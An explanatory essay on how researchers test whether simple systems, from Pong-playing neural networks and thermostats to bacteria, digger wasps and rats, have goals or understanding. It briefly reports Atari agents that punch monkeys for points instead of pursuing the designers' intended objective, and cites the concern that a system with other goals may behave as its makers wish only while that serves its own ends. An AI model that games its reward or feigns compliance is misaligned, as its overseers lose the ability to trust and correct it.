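# How to Tell Whether a Simple System Has Goals or Understanding

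## What the tests try to find out

Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about when a system pursues a goal and when it only responds to its inputs. Simple systems such as a thermostat, a dish of living nerve cells or an artificial neural network can perform a task reliably, and an observer can easily describe them as trying to do something. Researchers have proposed tests to decide whether such a system has a goal or the description is only convenient for the observer. Other tests are meant to determine whether the system understands what it is doing, which is a separate question.

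Much of the research uses Pong, an Atari video game modelled on table tennis. Two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of a screen while a ball bounces between them, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle.

### A player with one rule

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021) describes a computer Pong player that moves its paddle up if the ball is above it and down otherwise. The paper reports that the built-in opponent in the standard Atari version tracks the ball in the same way. Following this rule is enough to play well. According to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024), a player who presses buttons at random loses to the built-in opponent by an average of 20.7 points in a game that ends at 21. Human players beat it by 14.6.

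The rule compares two heights. It contains nothing about hits, points or the other player, and if the ball began to pass straight through the paddle, the program would keep following it. One would expect a program that wants to hit the ball to act differently depending on whether it does, and one that understands the game to have some grasp of how the ball, the paddles and the score depend on one another. Most of the tests are attempts to make expectations like these precise.

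An *input-output mapping* specifies the response to each input, but not how that response is produced. A *lookup table* is a stored list that pairs every possible input with a response, with no further processing. If the ball and the paddle can each be at 150 heights, a table with 22,500 lines would make the same moves as the one-line rule, and nobody watching the screen could tell which was being used. Different internal processes can therefore produce the same mapping, and the philosopher Ned Block used this point to argue against purely behavioural tests of intelligence.

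A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses actions in each situation. Researchers write π(a | s) for the probability that the system takes action a in situation s. If b is the height of the ball and p the height of the paddle, the one-rule player has this policy:

π(up | s) = 1 if b > p, and π(down | s) = 1 otherwise.

Anything that acts has some policy, so having one is not evidence of a goal. Being in a *closed loop*, where a system's output changes its next input, is not evidence of a goal either. A program playing Pong is in a closed loop because each paddle movement changes the next picture and may change the ball's path. If someone fed the program a recording of an old game, it would issue the same commands, but they would not change the next picture, so the loop would be open.

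A *goal* is an outcome that a system acts to bring about, and a system is *goal-directed* if it acts as it does because of the outcome the action tends to bring about. The word "because" is essential to this definition. Moving the paddle towards the ball tends to produce a hit, and the programmer chose the rule for that reason, but nothing in the program represents that tendency.

### Purpose, score and goal

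The programmer's purpose, the experimenter's score and the system's own goal, if it has one, are three different things. An experimenter could score a rolling stone by how close it gets to the bottom of a hill, but that would not mean the stone was aiming for the bottom.

The distinction is harder to maintain for systems that learn, because the score helps to shape them. In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Neuwirth and Riley used this method to train an *artificial neural network*, a calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value on. Their basic network took in the difference between two successive pictures of the game, ran it through a layer of 200 units, and produced one probability for "up"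 and one for "down". A lookup table covering every possible input would need 3 to the power of 7,680 lines, because the input had 80 by 96 positions, each holding −1, 0 or 1. The network instead computes each response, even for new pictures. The values its units take on for a given picture are its *internal activity*, which changes during play while the weights stay fixed.

The network received a reward of 1 when it scored a point, −1 when it conceded one and 0 otherwise. A point may come long after the move that won it, so the training procedure passed each reward back to earlier moves, multiplying it by 0.99 for every step. A move ten steps before a winning point earned about 0.90. Training then adjusted the weights to make moves followed by won points more likely and moves followed by lost points less likely. After about 6,000 rounds, the network often won its games.

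None of this gives the network a desire for points. Training uses the reward to adjust the weights, and the finished network receives only pictures. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a trained agent may not adopt its reward function as its goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the instruction someone gives a system in use from both the criterion used to train it and the objective that best describes its behaviour.

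Designers can also fail to reward what they want. According to the documentation for the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo tries to climb to her captive joey, but she earns more points by punching monkeys than by climbing. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents trained with points as the reward tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch. It is still an open question whether those agents had any goal, either punching or earning points.

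### Learning, goals, understanding and sentience

Reports about simple systems often fail to distinguish between claims that a system learns, is goal-directed, understands or is sentient, even though evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for the others.

Learning is the easiest to establish. *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024) classes it among the terms that researchers can measure, since it appears as a change in observable behaviour. Unlike the one-rule player, which never learns, the Pong player described in *Memento 3* (2026) predicts how the ball and paddles will move, and revises a written rulebook and the accompanying code where its predictions fail.

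A system can learn without acquiring a goal. Training may instill a fixed response that, like a habit, continues regardless of its results. A route planner that has never learned anything can still behave in a goal-directed way. It searches a map for the shortest way to a marked point and changes its route when someone moves the mark. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of what makes a system an agent, therefore treats learning and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions.

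Understanding has no settled definition. In Pong, it would plausibly include some grasp of why a shot off the edge of the paddle is hard to return, or of what would change if the other paddle vanished. A system may have goals without much understanding, or understanding without goals. An animal can follow a smell to food with little understanding of how smells travel, and a program could in principle have an excellent model of Pong without caring who wins.

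*Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* defines sentience as the capacity to consciously experience positive and negative states, which no game score measures. Some biologists mean much less by the word. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* applies it, at the simplest levels of life, to a kind of self-regulation without conscious experience. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) reported that cultured neurons had learned to play a simplified Pong. They called the behaviour goal-directed and proposed that such cultures meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, by Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023). The original team replied in *Scientific communication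 and the semantics of sentience*, by Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), that they had meant the word in a technical and deflationary sense. But a program that revises its own Pong rules might well be sentient in that sense too, and few people who read the title can have understood the word that way.

The word "intentional" is similarly ambiguous. Philosophers use *intentionality* for the property of being about something. A belief that the ball is high is about the ball, and a street map is about a city. In ordinary speech, people do something intentionally when they act on an intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes an influential account by Cohen and Levesque, who explain intention through persistent goals. An agent with a persistent goal stays committed to it until it believes that it has reached the goal or that it cannot. On this account, anything that acts on an intention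 must have beliefs, and so must have states that are about something. But a thing can be about something without having intentions, as a street map is.

These distinctions affect how people expect a system to behave. Someone who thinks a program wants to hit the ball will expect it to find another way when its usual one fails, while someone who thinks it follows a fixed rule will expect it to fail. Readers of a striking scientific paper also need to know which of the four claims its data support. The distinctions may matter morally too, since sentience is among the most widely accepted reasons for thinking that something matters for its own sake. In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue for caution with game-playing neuronal cultures because their design might cause artificial suffering.

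### Evidence from behaviour and from inside

In ordinary play, a system with a goal can make the same moves as one that follows a simple rule, so researchers change the conditions to tell them apart. Neuwirth and Riley tested their winning network against an opponent that tracked the ball only as it approached and otherwise moved at random. The network did no better than random play. They suspected it had been using the other paddle to tell where the ball was.

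Delfosse and colleagues confirmed the suspicion on similar players. They built a Pong player whose decisions a person can read step by step, and found that it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that the opponent's height and the ball's correlate at 0.996. When the team made the opponent invisible but left it in play, both the readable player and ordinary networks fell to the level of random play. A version of the readable player that never had access to the opponent's position could play both the altered game and the normal one, so the altered game was still winnable.

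A drop in performance could still mean that the new conditions are harder. To rule this out, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested both people and networks on 15 Atari games, altered mostly in ways that should make them easier. People improved on 13 of the games, while the networks got much worse on most of them. The paper concludes that the networks had been selecting "the right actions for the wrong reasons".

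The test shows which information the network's moves depended on. It doesn't show that such a network pursues a "side-goal" in place of the intended one, as Delfosse and colleagues say, because a player that badly wanted to hit the ball could also have relied on the wrong clue to find it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability, not the absence of a goal. They add that success can also mislead, because a system with some other goal may behave as its makers wish when that serves its own ends.

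Researchers therefore try to look inside the system, for example by drawing an importance map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used such maps on a network that beat the built-in Pong opponent over 95% of the time, and found that as the ball approached, the maps highlighted little besides the network's own paddle. But a map can show that an object matters without showing why. Delfosse and colleagues' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that their network had sound reasons for its moves, yet its play collapsed once the opponent disappeared.

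A narrower test uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. For Pong, a researcher might record the values of the 200 units at thousands of moments, train the probe to tell from them whether the ball is in the upper half of the screen, and then test it on moments it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) argues that the next step is to manipulate the state the probe reads and see whether the computation changes as predicted.

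An *intervention* changes one part of a system or its environment to see what else changes. Hiding the opponent's paddle was an intervention on the environment. *ManipScope* (2026) intervenes inside a robot-control model. It runs the model twice on the same scene with different instructions, and copies internal states from one run into the other. If those states guide action, the robot's planned movement should shift towards the target named in the instruction for the run they came from. The direction of the shift matters because almost any disturbance inside a network will change its output somehow.

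*Ablation*, the bluntest intervention, removes or silences a component to see whether performance depends on it. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) follows its probes with ablations, setting memory traces to zero in trained agents or switching off parts of their circuitry. A drop in performance shows that performance depended on the component, but the component may have supported movement in general and had nothing to do with a goal.

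Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either kind of evidence can settle whether a system has goals. Both kinds require someone to decide beforehand what counts as the goal, and a mouse that runs towards cheese may be seeking that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which seems too strong for their own example. If an experimenter swaps the cheese for another piece, or feeds the mouse first, the three descriptions no longer predict the same behaviour. Such experiments can rule out many descriptions of the goal, though they may never single out one.

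## Feedback, persistence and flexible behaviour

The one-rule Pong player moves its paddle towards the ball, and each correct move shrinks the gap between them. Engineers call this kind of correction negative feedback, and *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed that purposeful behaviour depends on it. The essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

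### Steering by error

Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour from the outside, by how an object and its surroundings affect each other. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for its own output, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as in the flight of a thrown stone. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation in time or space to another object or event.

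They did not think every machine has a purpose in this sense. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's hands do not move towards any final condition. Reaching a target is not part of how a gun works, since a person can fire it at random, but it is part of how a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism works.

Feedback, in the broad sense, means that some of a device's output returns to it as input. An amplifier may add part of its output to the incoming signal, but this positive feedback does not correct errors. In negative feedback, the remaining distance to the goal controls the behaviour, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would overshoot it. The 1943 essay reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), Christian Wolff coined "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural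 philosophy that explains things by their ends. Critics had long complained that such explanations make a future event cause an earlier one. Feedback avoids this problem because the device responds to its present distance from the goal.

The thermostat, which the essay does not discuss, has become the standard example. Self-correcting devices are much older than the theory. *The Things We Do* describes the water clock of Ktesibios, who had to keep the water in a vessel at a constant level so that it would flow out at a constant rate, and compares his solution to the modern flush toilet. A thermostat does the same for temperature. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees. If T is the temperature of the room, the error is

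e = 20 − T.

A simple thermostat turns the heater on when the room is more than 0.5 degrees below the target temperature, turns it off when the room is more than 0.5 degrees above it, and otherwise leaves the heater as it is. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the heater comes on until the room is warm enough again. In colder weather the heater runs for more of each hour. A timer that ran the heater for twenty minutes an hour might keep the room just as warm on an average day, but it would not run the heater longer when someone opened a window.

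A torpedo that homes on sound can work in a similar way. Two underwater microphones pick up the noise of a ship's engines, and if the noise is louder on the right, the rudder turns the torpedo to the right. The error is the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the sound. If the ship changes course, the angle changes and the rudder turns the torpedo to reduce it.

Correction can also go wrong. If the rudder responds too strongly or too late, the torpedo swings past the right heading, swings back further, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared the torpedo to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand shakes more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

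"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also ranks feedback behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating its movement, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone. Under the paper's classification, behaviour can be teleological without prediction, so the amoeba and the simplest torpedo both qualify.

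The essay is unclear about whether all purposeful behaviour needs feedback. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it includes a category of purposeful behaviour without any. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast to adjust to the frog's movements during the strike. The signals that matter presumably came earlier, when the snake took aim. If so, not all purposeful behaviour involves feedback during the movement.

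### Objections, and searches for things that do not exist

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the essay in 1950. In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything in it, including their criteria for purposefulness, their definition of behaviour, their use of the word "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition.

The terms "correlation" and "final condition" cause trouble because they are so broad. A tile that slides off a roof comes to rest at some exact distance from the garden gate, which is a definite relation to another object. If an observer has to decide which relations count as goals, the purpose seems to belong to the observer. Taylor also pointed out that people need not watch their own behaviour to learn what they are trying to do. If that is right, outward behaviour is at best evidence of a purpose.

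Rosenblueth and colleagues had already admitted that their definition was vague. They defended the concept of purpose by pointing to voluntary action, in which someone chooses a goal, such as lifting a glass, and the muscles then contract without separate commands. Feedback was meant to make the definition precise, and it does rule out the tile, since no signal from the gate altered its fall.

The feedback account does not deal with cases where the goal object is missing. Someone may search the house for keys she left on a train, and others have searched for the fountain of youth, but no signals from the keys or the fountain can guide the search. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up, and concludes that feedback alone cannot define goal-directedness. The objection does not apply to the thermostat, because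 its goal is a state of the room. If the boiler breaks, the room may never reach 20 degrees, but the difference between its temperature and the setting still provides an error. A sound-guided torpedo in an empty sea is a harder case, because without a sound there is no error.

One reply is that the torpedo would steer towards a ship if there were one. But it would also steer towards a loudspeaker that made the same noise, so this does not settle whether its goal is a ship or a sound. Okasha allows that hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it better to look inside the system. The biologist Ernst Mayr did this. He argued that an evolved program, which he thought of as mainly genetic, starts and guides each goal-directed process. The program exists before the process begins, even if the endpoint never does. Okasha considers the genetic program a metaphor at best, because genes constantly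 react to their surroundings. He suggests that goal-directed systems might instead share an inner state that represents the goal.

### Exact conditions and the marble in the bowl

Other writers considered only outward behaviour and tried to define its pattern more exactly. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), looked for a property that people, simpler organisms and machines could share. He noticed that a goal-directed response fits its circumstances because both depend on something that happened earlier. He called this relation *directive correlation*.

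Take the torpedo again. Let c be the course that the ship takes, E(c) the ship's later position, and R(c) the path that the torpedo follows. The response R is directively correlated with the circumstance E, with respect to a goal G, if the following hold over some range of values of c:

- a change in c changes both E and R;
- G follows from every matched pair, R(c) with E(c);
- G does not follow from a mismatched pair, R(c) with E(c′).

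If the ship turns north, the torpedo turns north and hits it. If the ship had turned south and the torpedo had still turned north, the torpedo would have missed. An explosion large enough to destroy every ship in the area would fail the last condition, because it would not need to match anything. The range of c also measures ability, because a torpedo that can follow only gentle turns has a smaller range of c than one that can follow sharp turns. The definition also covers the snake, because the frog's position determines both where the frog is and where the snake's head goes. The snake needs no feedback during the strike.

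*Goal-directed systems and the good*, by Bedau, sets out two conditions that the philosopher Ernest Nagel used for goal-directedness. A system is *plastic* with respect to a state if it can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if, within limits, it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the state. The standard example is how the body keeps the blood at about 90% water. If the level rises much above this, the kidneys remove more water. If it falls much below, the muscles release water into the blood.

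A marble in a bowl meets both conditions as well. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and after a push it comes back. For a small marble in a round bowl, ignoring its spin, the force that returns it is approximately

F = −(mg/r)x,

where m is the marble's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, r is the radius of the bowl and x is the distance from the lowest point. The force is proportional to the error and points the opposite way, exactly as an engineer might arrange it in a controller. Friction then brings the marble to rest. A pendulum swinging through a small angle obeys the same equation, with the length of its string in place of r, and air resistance brings it to rest too. Hardly anyone thinks that the marble or the pendulum is trying to get to the bottom. Nagel conceded that without a further condition the label would fit "well nigh all processes".

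He also required the variables to be independent, meaning that at any given moment the value of one must be compatible with any value of the others. The marble in the bowl fails this condition because its position determines the force on it. The water level in the blood and the rate at which the kidneys work meet it, since any level is compatible with any rate if one ignores how the body connects them.

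Bedau examines six versions of this idea and rejects them all. One version requires the system to have at least two independent variables. This excludes the ideal marble but admits a pendulum on a rubber band, because the band's length changes with the temperature. Most real pendulums have some complication of this kind. Another version requires two independent forces to restore the system. This excludes the rubber pendulum but admits a steel bob swinging over a magnet, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles respond to the water level and not to each other.

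Another version requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones. That rules out the pendulums, but also most real cases, since a working goal-directed system keeps the two in balance. Nagel therefore made an exception for balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, which shows that the balance came from the way the parts fit together. Bedau replies that the marble's balance also depends on how its parts fit together, since the marble stops coming back if someone smashes the bowl. He also thinks that adding complexity doesn't help. He imagines a pendulum with a waterfall-powered magnet and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the traffic on the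 Golden Gate Bridge, and argues that it has no goal even though its causes are very indirect.

None of the six versions mentions energy, but the 1943 essay suggests a way to use it. In that essay, only active behaviour can be purposeful. The marble's return is passive because the push that displaced it supplied the energy, whereas a heater draws its energy from fuel, which a small signal from the thermostat controls. This test excludes the marble and the plain pendulum. However, Rosenblueth and colleagues also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the energy stays outside the bird. The test would therefore exclude a bird soaring towards its nest, which surely has a goal if any bird does.

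Bedau concludes that the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl is not goal-directed because it has no value. Suppose an animal keeps its balance using an organ with a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity. The body moves exactly as the marble did, but its return to the bottom is now good for the animal, and it seems natural to say that the organ serves the goal of balance. On this view, a goal-directed system's behaviour must benefit something that has interests of its own. A governor or a thermostat qualifies because it benefits the people who use it.

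This has the advantage of explaining malfunction. A thermostat with a faulty sensor may persistently hold the room at 30 degrees, and Nagel's two conditions alone would make 30 its goal. But creatures also pursue things that do them no good, as addicts do, so the benefit cannot always come from the particular behaviour. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama instead explain error as a lack of coordination among a system's own goals and its routines for perceiving and moving. They apply this idea to infants who have found a toy in one place several times and keep reaching there after watching someone hide it elsewhere.

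### Reaching the same end by new means

A marble always returns by the same means, so a better sign of a goal may be that a system finds another way when the usual one is blocked. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James illustrated this by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Both move straight towards what attracts them if nothing is in the way. But filings drawn to a magnet press against a card placed in their way, whereas Romeo climbs a wall or goes round it to reach Juliet. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". He treated the pursuit of ends, together with the choice of means, as a mark of mind.

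A thermostat does badly by this standard. It can run the heater for longer, but if the heater breaks, it cannot close the curtains or light a fire. The simple torpedo will run into a rock between it and the ship.

Taking a different path around an obstacle is not enough by itself to show that a system has a goal, since a stream also flows round a boulder. Romeo, unlike the stream, can walk away from Juliet to fetch a ladder. A system that can only reduce its distance from the goal will get stuck if every route there starts by moving away from it, as water does behind a dam. This kind of detour is therefore a harder test than returning after a push.

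An animal may take a detour that looks planned when it is only following a simple rule. *Portia* spiders will go round an obstacle to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. They appear to study the ground first, as if planning a route, but Okasha describes experiments in which the spider followed a rule of thumb based on horizontal lines in its field of vision. The rule usually leads the spider to its prey.

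### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

Bacteria also reach their destinations by varied paths. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long filaments. When the motors at their base turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and drive the cell forward in a fairly straight *run* that lasts about a second. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second. The cell cannot steer towards a chosen point, and after each tumble it sets off in a new, largely random direction.

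The cell is also too small to get much from comparing the concentration of a chemical at its two ends, so it makes the comparison over time:

1. Receptors on its surface bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate. If the cell is swimming up the gradient, more of them bind.
2. The binding makes an enzyme attached to the receptors less active. The enzyme then produces less of the signal that turns the motors clockwise.
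3. Tumbles become rarer, so the cell keeps going in the direction that was taking it upwards.
4. A slower reaction modifies the receptors until the enzyme returns to its usual activity. Because this takes time, the modification serves as a short memory of the recent concentration, and the cell responds to a change in concentration more than to its level.
5. If the concentration stops rising or falls, tumbles become more frequent again, and the cell soon tries another direction.

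To simplify, suppose a cell can move only up or down the gradient, chooses its direction at random after each tumble, and swims at 20 micrometres per second. If upward runs last 1.5 seconds on average and downward runs 1 second, an average pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down. It gains 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, or 4 per second, even though it chooses its directions by chance.

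The process is plastic, because the cell can start anywhere, and persistent, because the same bias brings the cell back if a current carries it away. The cell can also get around an obstacle, since a tumble eventually points it in a useful direction. Mayr therefore counted such movement as goal-directed, and gave the example of a bacterium that swims to an area with more oxygen.

The goal is much less clear. Negative feedback inside the cell holds the activity of an enzyme steady, but nobody would say that the bacterium swims in order to do that. Food is a more natural candidate, but *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Okasha discusses a similar case from the philosopher Larry Wright. Plankton move up and down in the water each day in response to light, but they probably benefit from something that varies with light, such as safety from predators. Their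 persistence in responding to light does not show whether light or safety is the goal. Experiments that devalue an outcome, by making it less wanted, address such questions more directly.

### The wasp that repeated itself

The best-known example of inflexible behaviour is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket for her young to eat and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. In the usual telling, the experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

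*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote through the literature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted it in 1973 as a case in which a mechanical explanation replaces one based on beliefs and desires. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter repeated it in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. Dennett later used the word for the fear that humans might be like this too, and so lack free will. Both took the story from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote a popular book about the brain.

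The French naturalist Henri Fabre ran the experiment and published it in 1879. He did move one wasp's cricket forty times with the same result, and the other wasps he tested in that colony were just as stubborn. But at a second colony, wasps of the same species dragged the cricket in after a few attempts. At a third, the wasps were stubborn again. Fabre, who believed instincts were fixed, treated the second colony as the exception.

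Later observers also had mixed results. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp that hunts grasshoppers. She pulled the prey straight in after they had moved it five times on the first day and four times on the next. On the last day she went back inside seven times before dragging it in. In the fullest study that Keijzer found, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve went back inside every time, ten stopped doing so and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

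The counterevidence was available from the start. Wooldridge's probable source, a 1931 biology book, described Fabre's forty repetitions and, in the same paragraph, the Peckhams' different result. Wooldridge reported only Fabre's result, and cognitive scientists copied his version for decades without checking it. Keijzer thinks the story lasted partly because writers could use it either to separate human minds from insect ones or to argue that they are alike. He also suggests that it appeals to a human habit of automatically sorting things into agents and non-agents.

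The repeated visits may also have a use. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, pointed out that some wasps enter the burrow to turn round, so they can come out head first and seize the prey. Such a wasp has to learn to turn somewhere else before it can skip the visit. Brockmann thought that repeatedly repositioning the prey was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can get stuck in the nest if the wasp pulls it in the wrong way.

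This makes the test hard to interpret in either direction. Fabre's stubborn wasp was very persistent in Nagel's sense, since she brought the cricket back every time, but she never changed her method. A wasp that drops the visit after the fourth trial does better, but this alone doesn't show that she is considering what will happen to the cricket, because a response that weakens with repetition would have the same effect.

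Teschner's wasp number 91 is more impressive. The wasp was working on a steep slope, where caterpillars often slide away. Six times she brought her caterpillar to the entrance, turned round, and failed to grab it in time. On the seventh attempt she seized it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it to a point above the hole, held it with her legs as she turned, and pulled it in. This is much closer to what James had in mind, though it is a single observation.

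### Which systems pass

If feedback and persistence are enough for a system to have a goal, then thermostats, engine governors, homing torpedoes, kidneys and bacteria all have goals, while clocks and guns do not. By this test, the one-rule Pong player also has a goal, but it is only to keep the paddle level with the ball, not to hit the ball or score points.

Even if goals come in degrees, with the thermostat near the bottom, the criterion doesn't rule out things even lower on the scale. Nagel doubted whether the line between goal-directed systems and others had an objective basis. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes Nagel's observation that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because each was moving to its natural place, a classification that later physicists abandoned.

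Okasha raises the possibility that people project goals onto whatever behaves as if it were aiming at something. A tadpole becoming a frog, an injured salamander regrowing a limb and a salmon finding its home stream all reliably reach an endpoint despite disturbances. But the mechanisms are quite different, and understanding one doesn't help a biologist understand the others.

The criterion also fits people poorly, although they are the clearest case of goal-directed behaviour. As Okasha notes, people often drop or change a goal at the first difficulty. Someone who finds the library locked and goes home has shown less persistence than a marble, but still had a goal in going there.

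## Changing the value of an outcome or what an action causes

To test whether a system acts because of an outcome, researchers can make the outcome less valuable to the system, or stop the action from causing it, and see whether the action declines. This test is more direct than looking for persistence, because a habit can be as persistent as purposeful action.

*Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) gives the example of a light switch. Someone may press it because she wants to read and knows that it controls the lamp, or because she always presses it when she enters a dark room. If she knows that the switch is broken, wanting to read no longer gives her a reason to press it, but she may still press it out of habit.

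In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this distinction into a criterion. They proposed that an action is goal-directed if it depends on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes the outcome, and if the two combine rationally to produce it. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the desire criterion and the belief criterion, and suggests that the terms carry some unnecessary theory. The tests only require behaviour to respond in the right way to changes in the outcome's value and in what the action causes, not the rich mental life that the words "desire" and "belief" suggest.

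### The logic of the two tests

The main rival explanation goes back to Edward Thorndike, who in the 1890s shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a string or pressing a lever. The cats escaped faster with practice, and Thorndike concluded that a good result strengthens the link between a situation and a response. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, explains that on this theory the result only strengthens the response and is not part of what the cat learns. Afterwards the box is enough to trigger the response, so such a cat acts from habit and has no goal.

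In *outcome devaluation*, an experimenter makes an outcome less wanted after training, then tests whether the action that produced it declines without retraining. For example, the experimenter might make a rat ill after it eats the food used in training, or let it eat its fill just before the test. If the situation alone triggers the response, the rat should respond as often as before, since nothing has weakened the link between the two. If the rat acts to get the food, it should respond less often.

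If an animal does something less often after the outcome loses its value, the behavior isn't a pure habit. But the animal may only be approaching a place or signal that it associates with food, which animals do even when approaching does them no good. Blaisdell describes an experiment in which a tone announced food, but the experimenter withheld the food whenever a rat went to the food tray during the tone. The rats still learned to go to the tray. Spoiling the food would probably have made them go less often, even though going there during the tone had never gotten them food.

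*Contingency degradation* addresses this possibility by making the outcome as likely without the action as with it, then checking whether the action declines. For a rat pressing a lever, the contingency is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose a pellet arrives in 5% of the seconds in which the rat presses and in none of the others, so ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers pellets in 5% of the other seconds, ΔP falls to 0. The box is now a better sign of food, but pressing no longer makes food more likely, so a rat that pressed in order to get food should stop. In an *omission schedule*, a press cancels or delays the food, which makes ΔP negative.

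Colwill and Rescorla combined these ideas in experiments that Blaisdell reports. Their rats could press a lever or pull a chain. One action earned sugar solution and the other earned food pellets. When the experimenters paired one food with a mild toxin, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and carried on with the other. Giving the rats one food for free also reduced only the action that earned that food. A general loss of appetite or a dislike of the box would have affected both actions.

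### Adams and Dickinson's rats

The first attempts to find a devaluation effect in rats pressing a lever all failed. The first success was in 1981, when Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments with hungry rats. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe the procedure, and Nelson gives the amount of training:

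1. Each rat pressed a lever to earn either sugar pellets or grain pellets. Pellets of the other kind arrived free, whatever the rat did. The rats earned 50 pellets at one press each, then 50 more at an average of nine presses each, or roughly 500 presses for 100 pellets.
2. The experimenters took the lever away and made one kind of pellet unpleasant by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which upsets the stomach. For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for others it was the free kind. The pairings continued until the rats refused to eat that food.
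3. The experimenters put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they earned pressed the lever less than those that had learned to dislike the free ones. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The rats could not have associated pressing with nausea, because the lever was absent when they were ill. No food arrived during the test, so the disliked pellets could not have punished them for pressing. The rats must have combined two things they had learned at different times: which pellets the lever produced, and that those pellets were now unpleasant.

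Rats can fail this test even when they are acting to get the food. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe an experimenter who makes hungry rats thirsty and expects them to value sugar solution differently. The rats' behaviour changes only if they have already had a chance to consume the solution and food pellets while thirsty. If they haven't, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that they had no goal.

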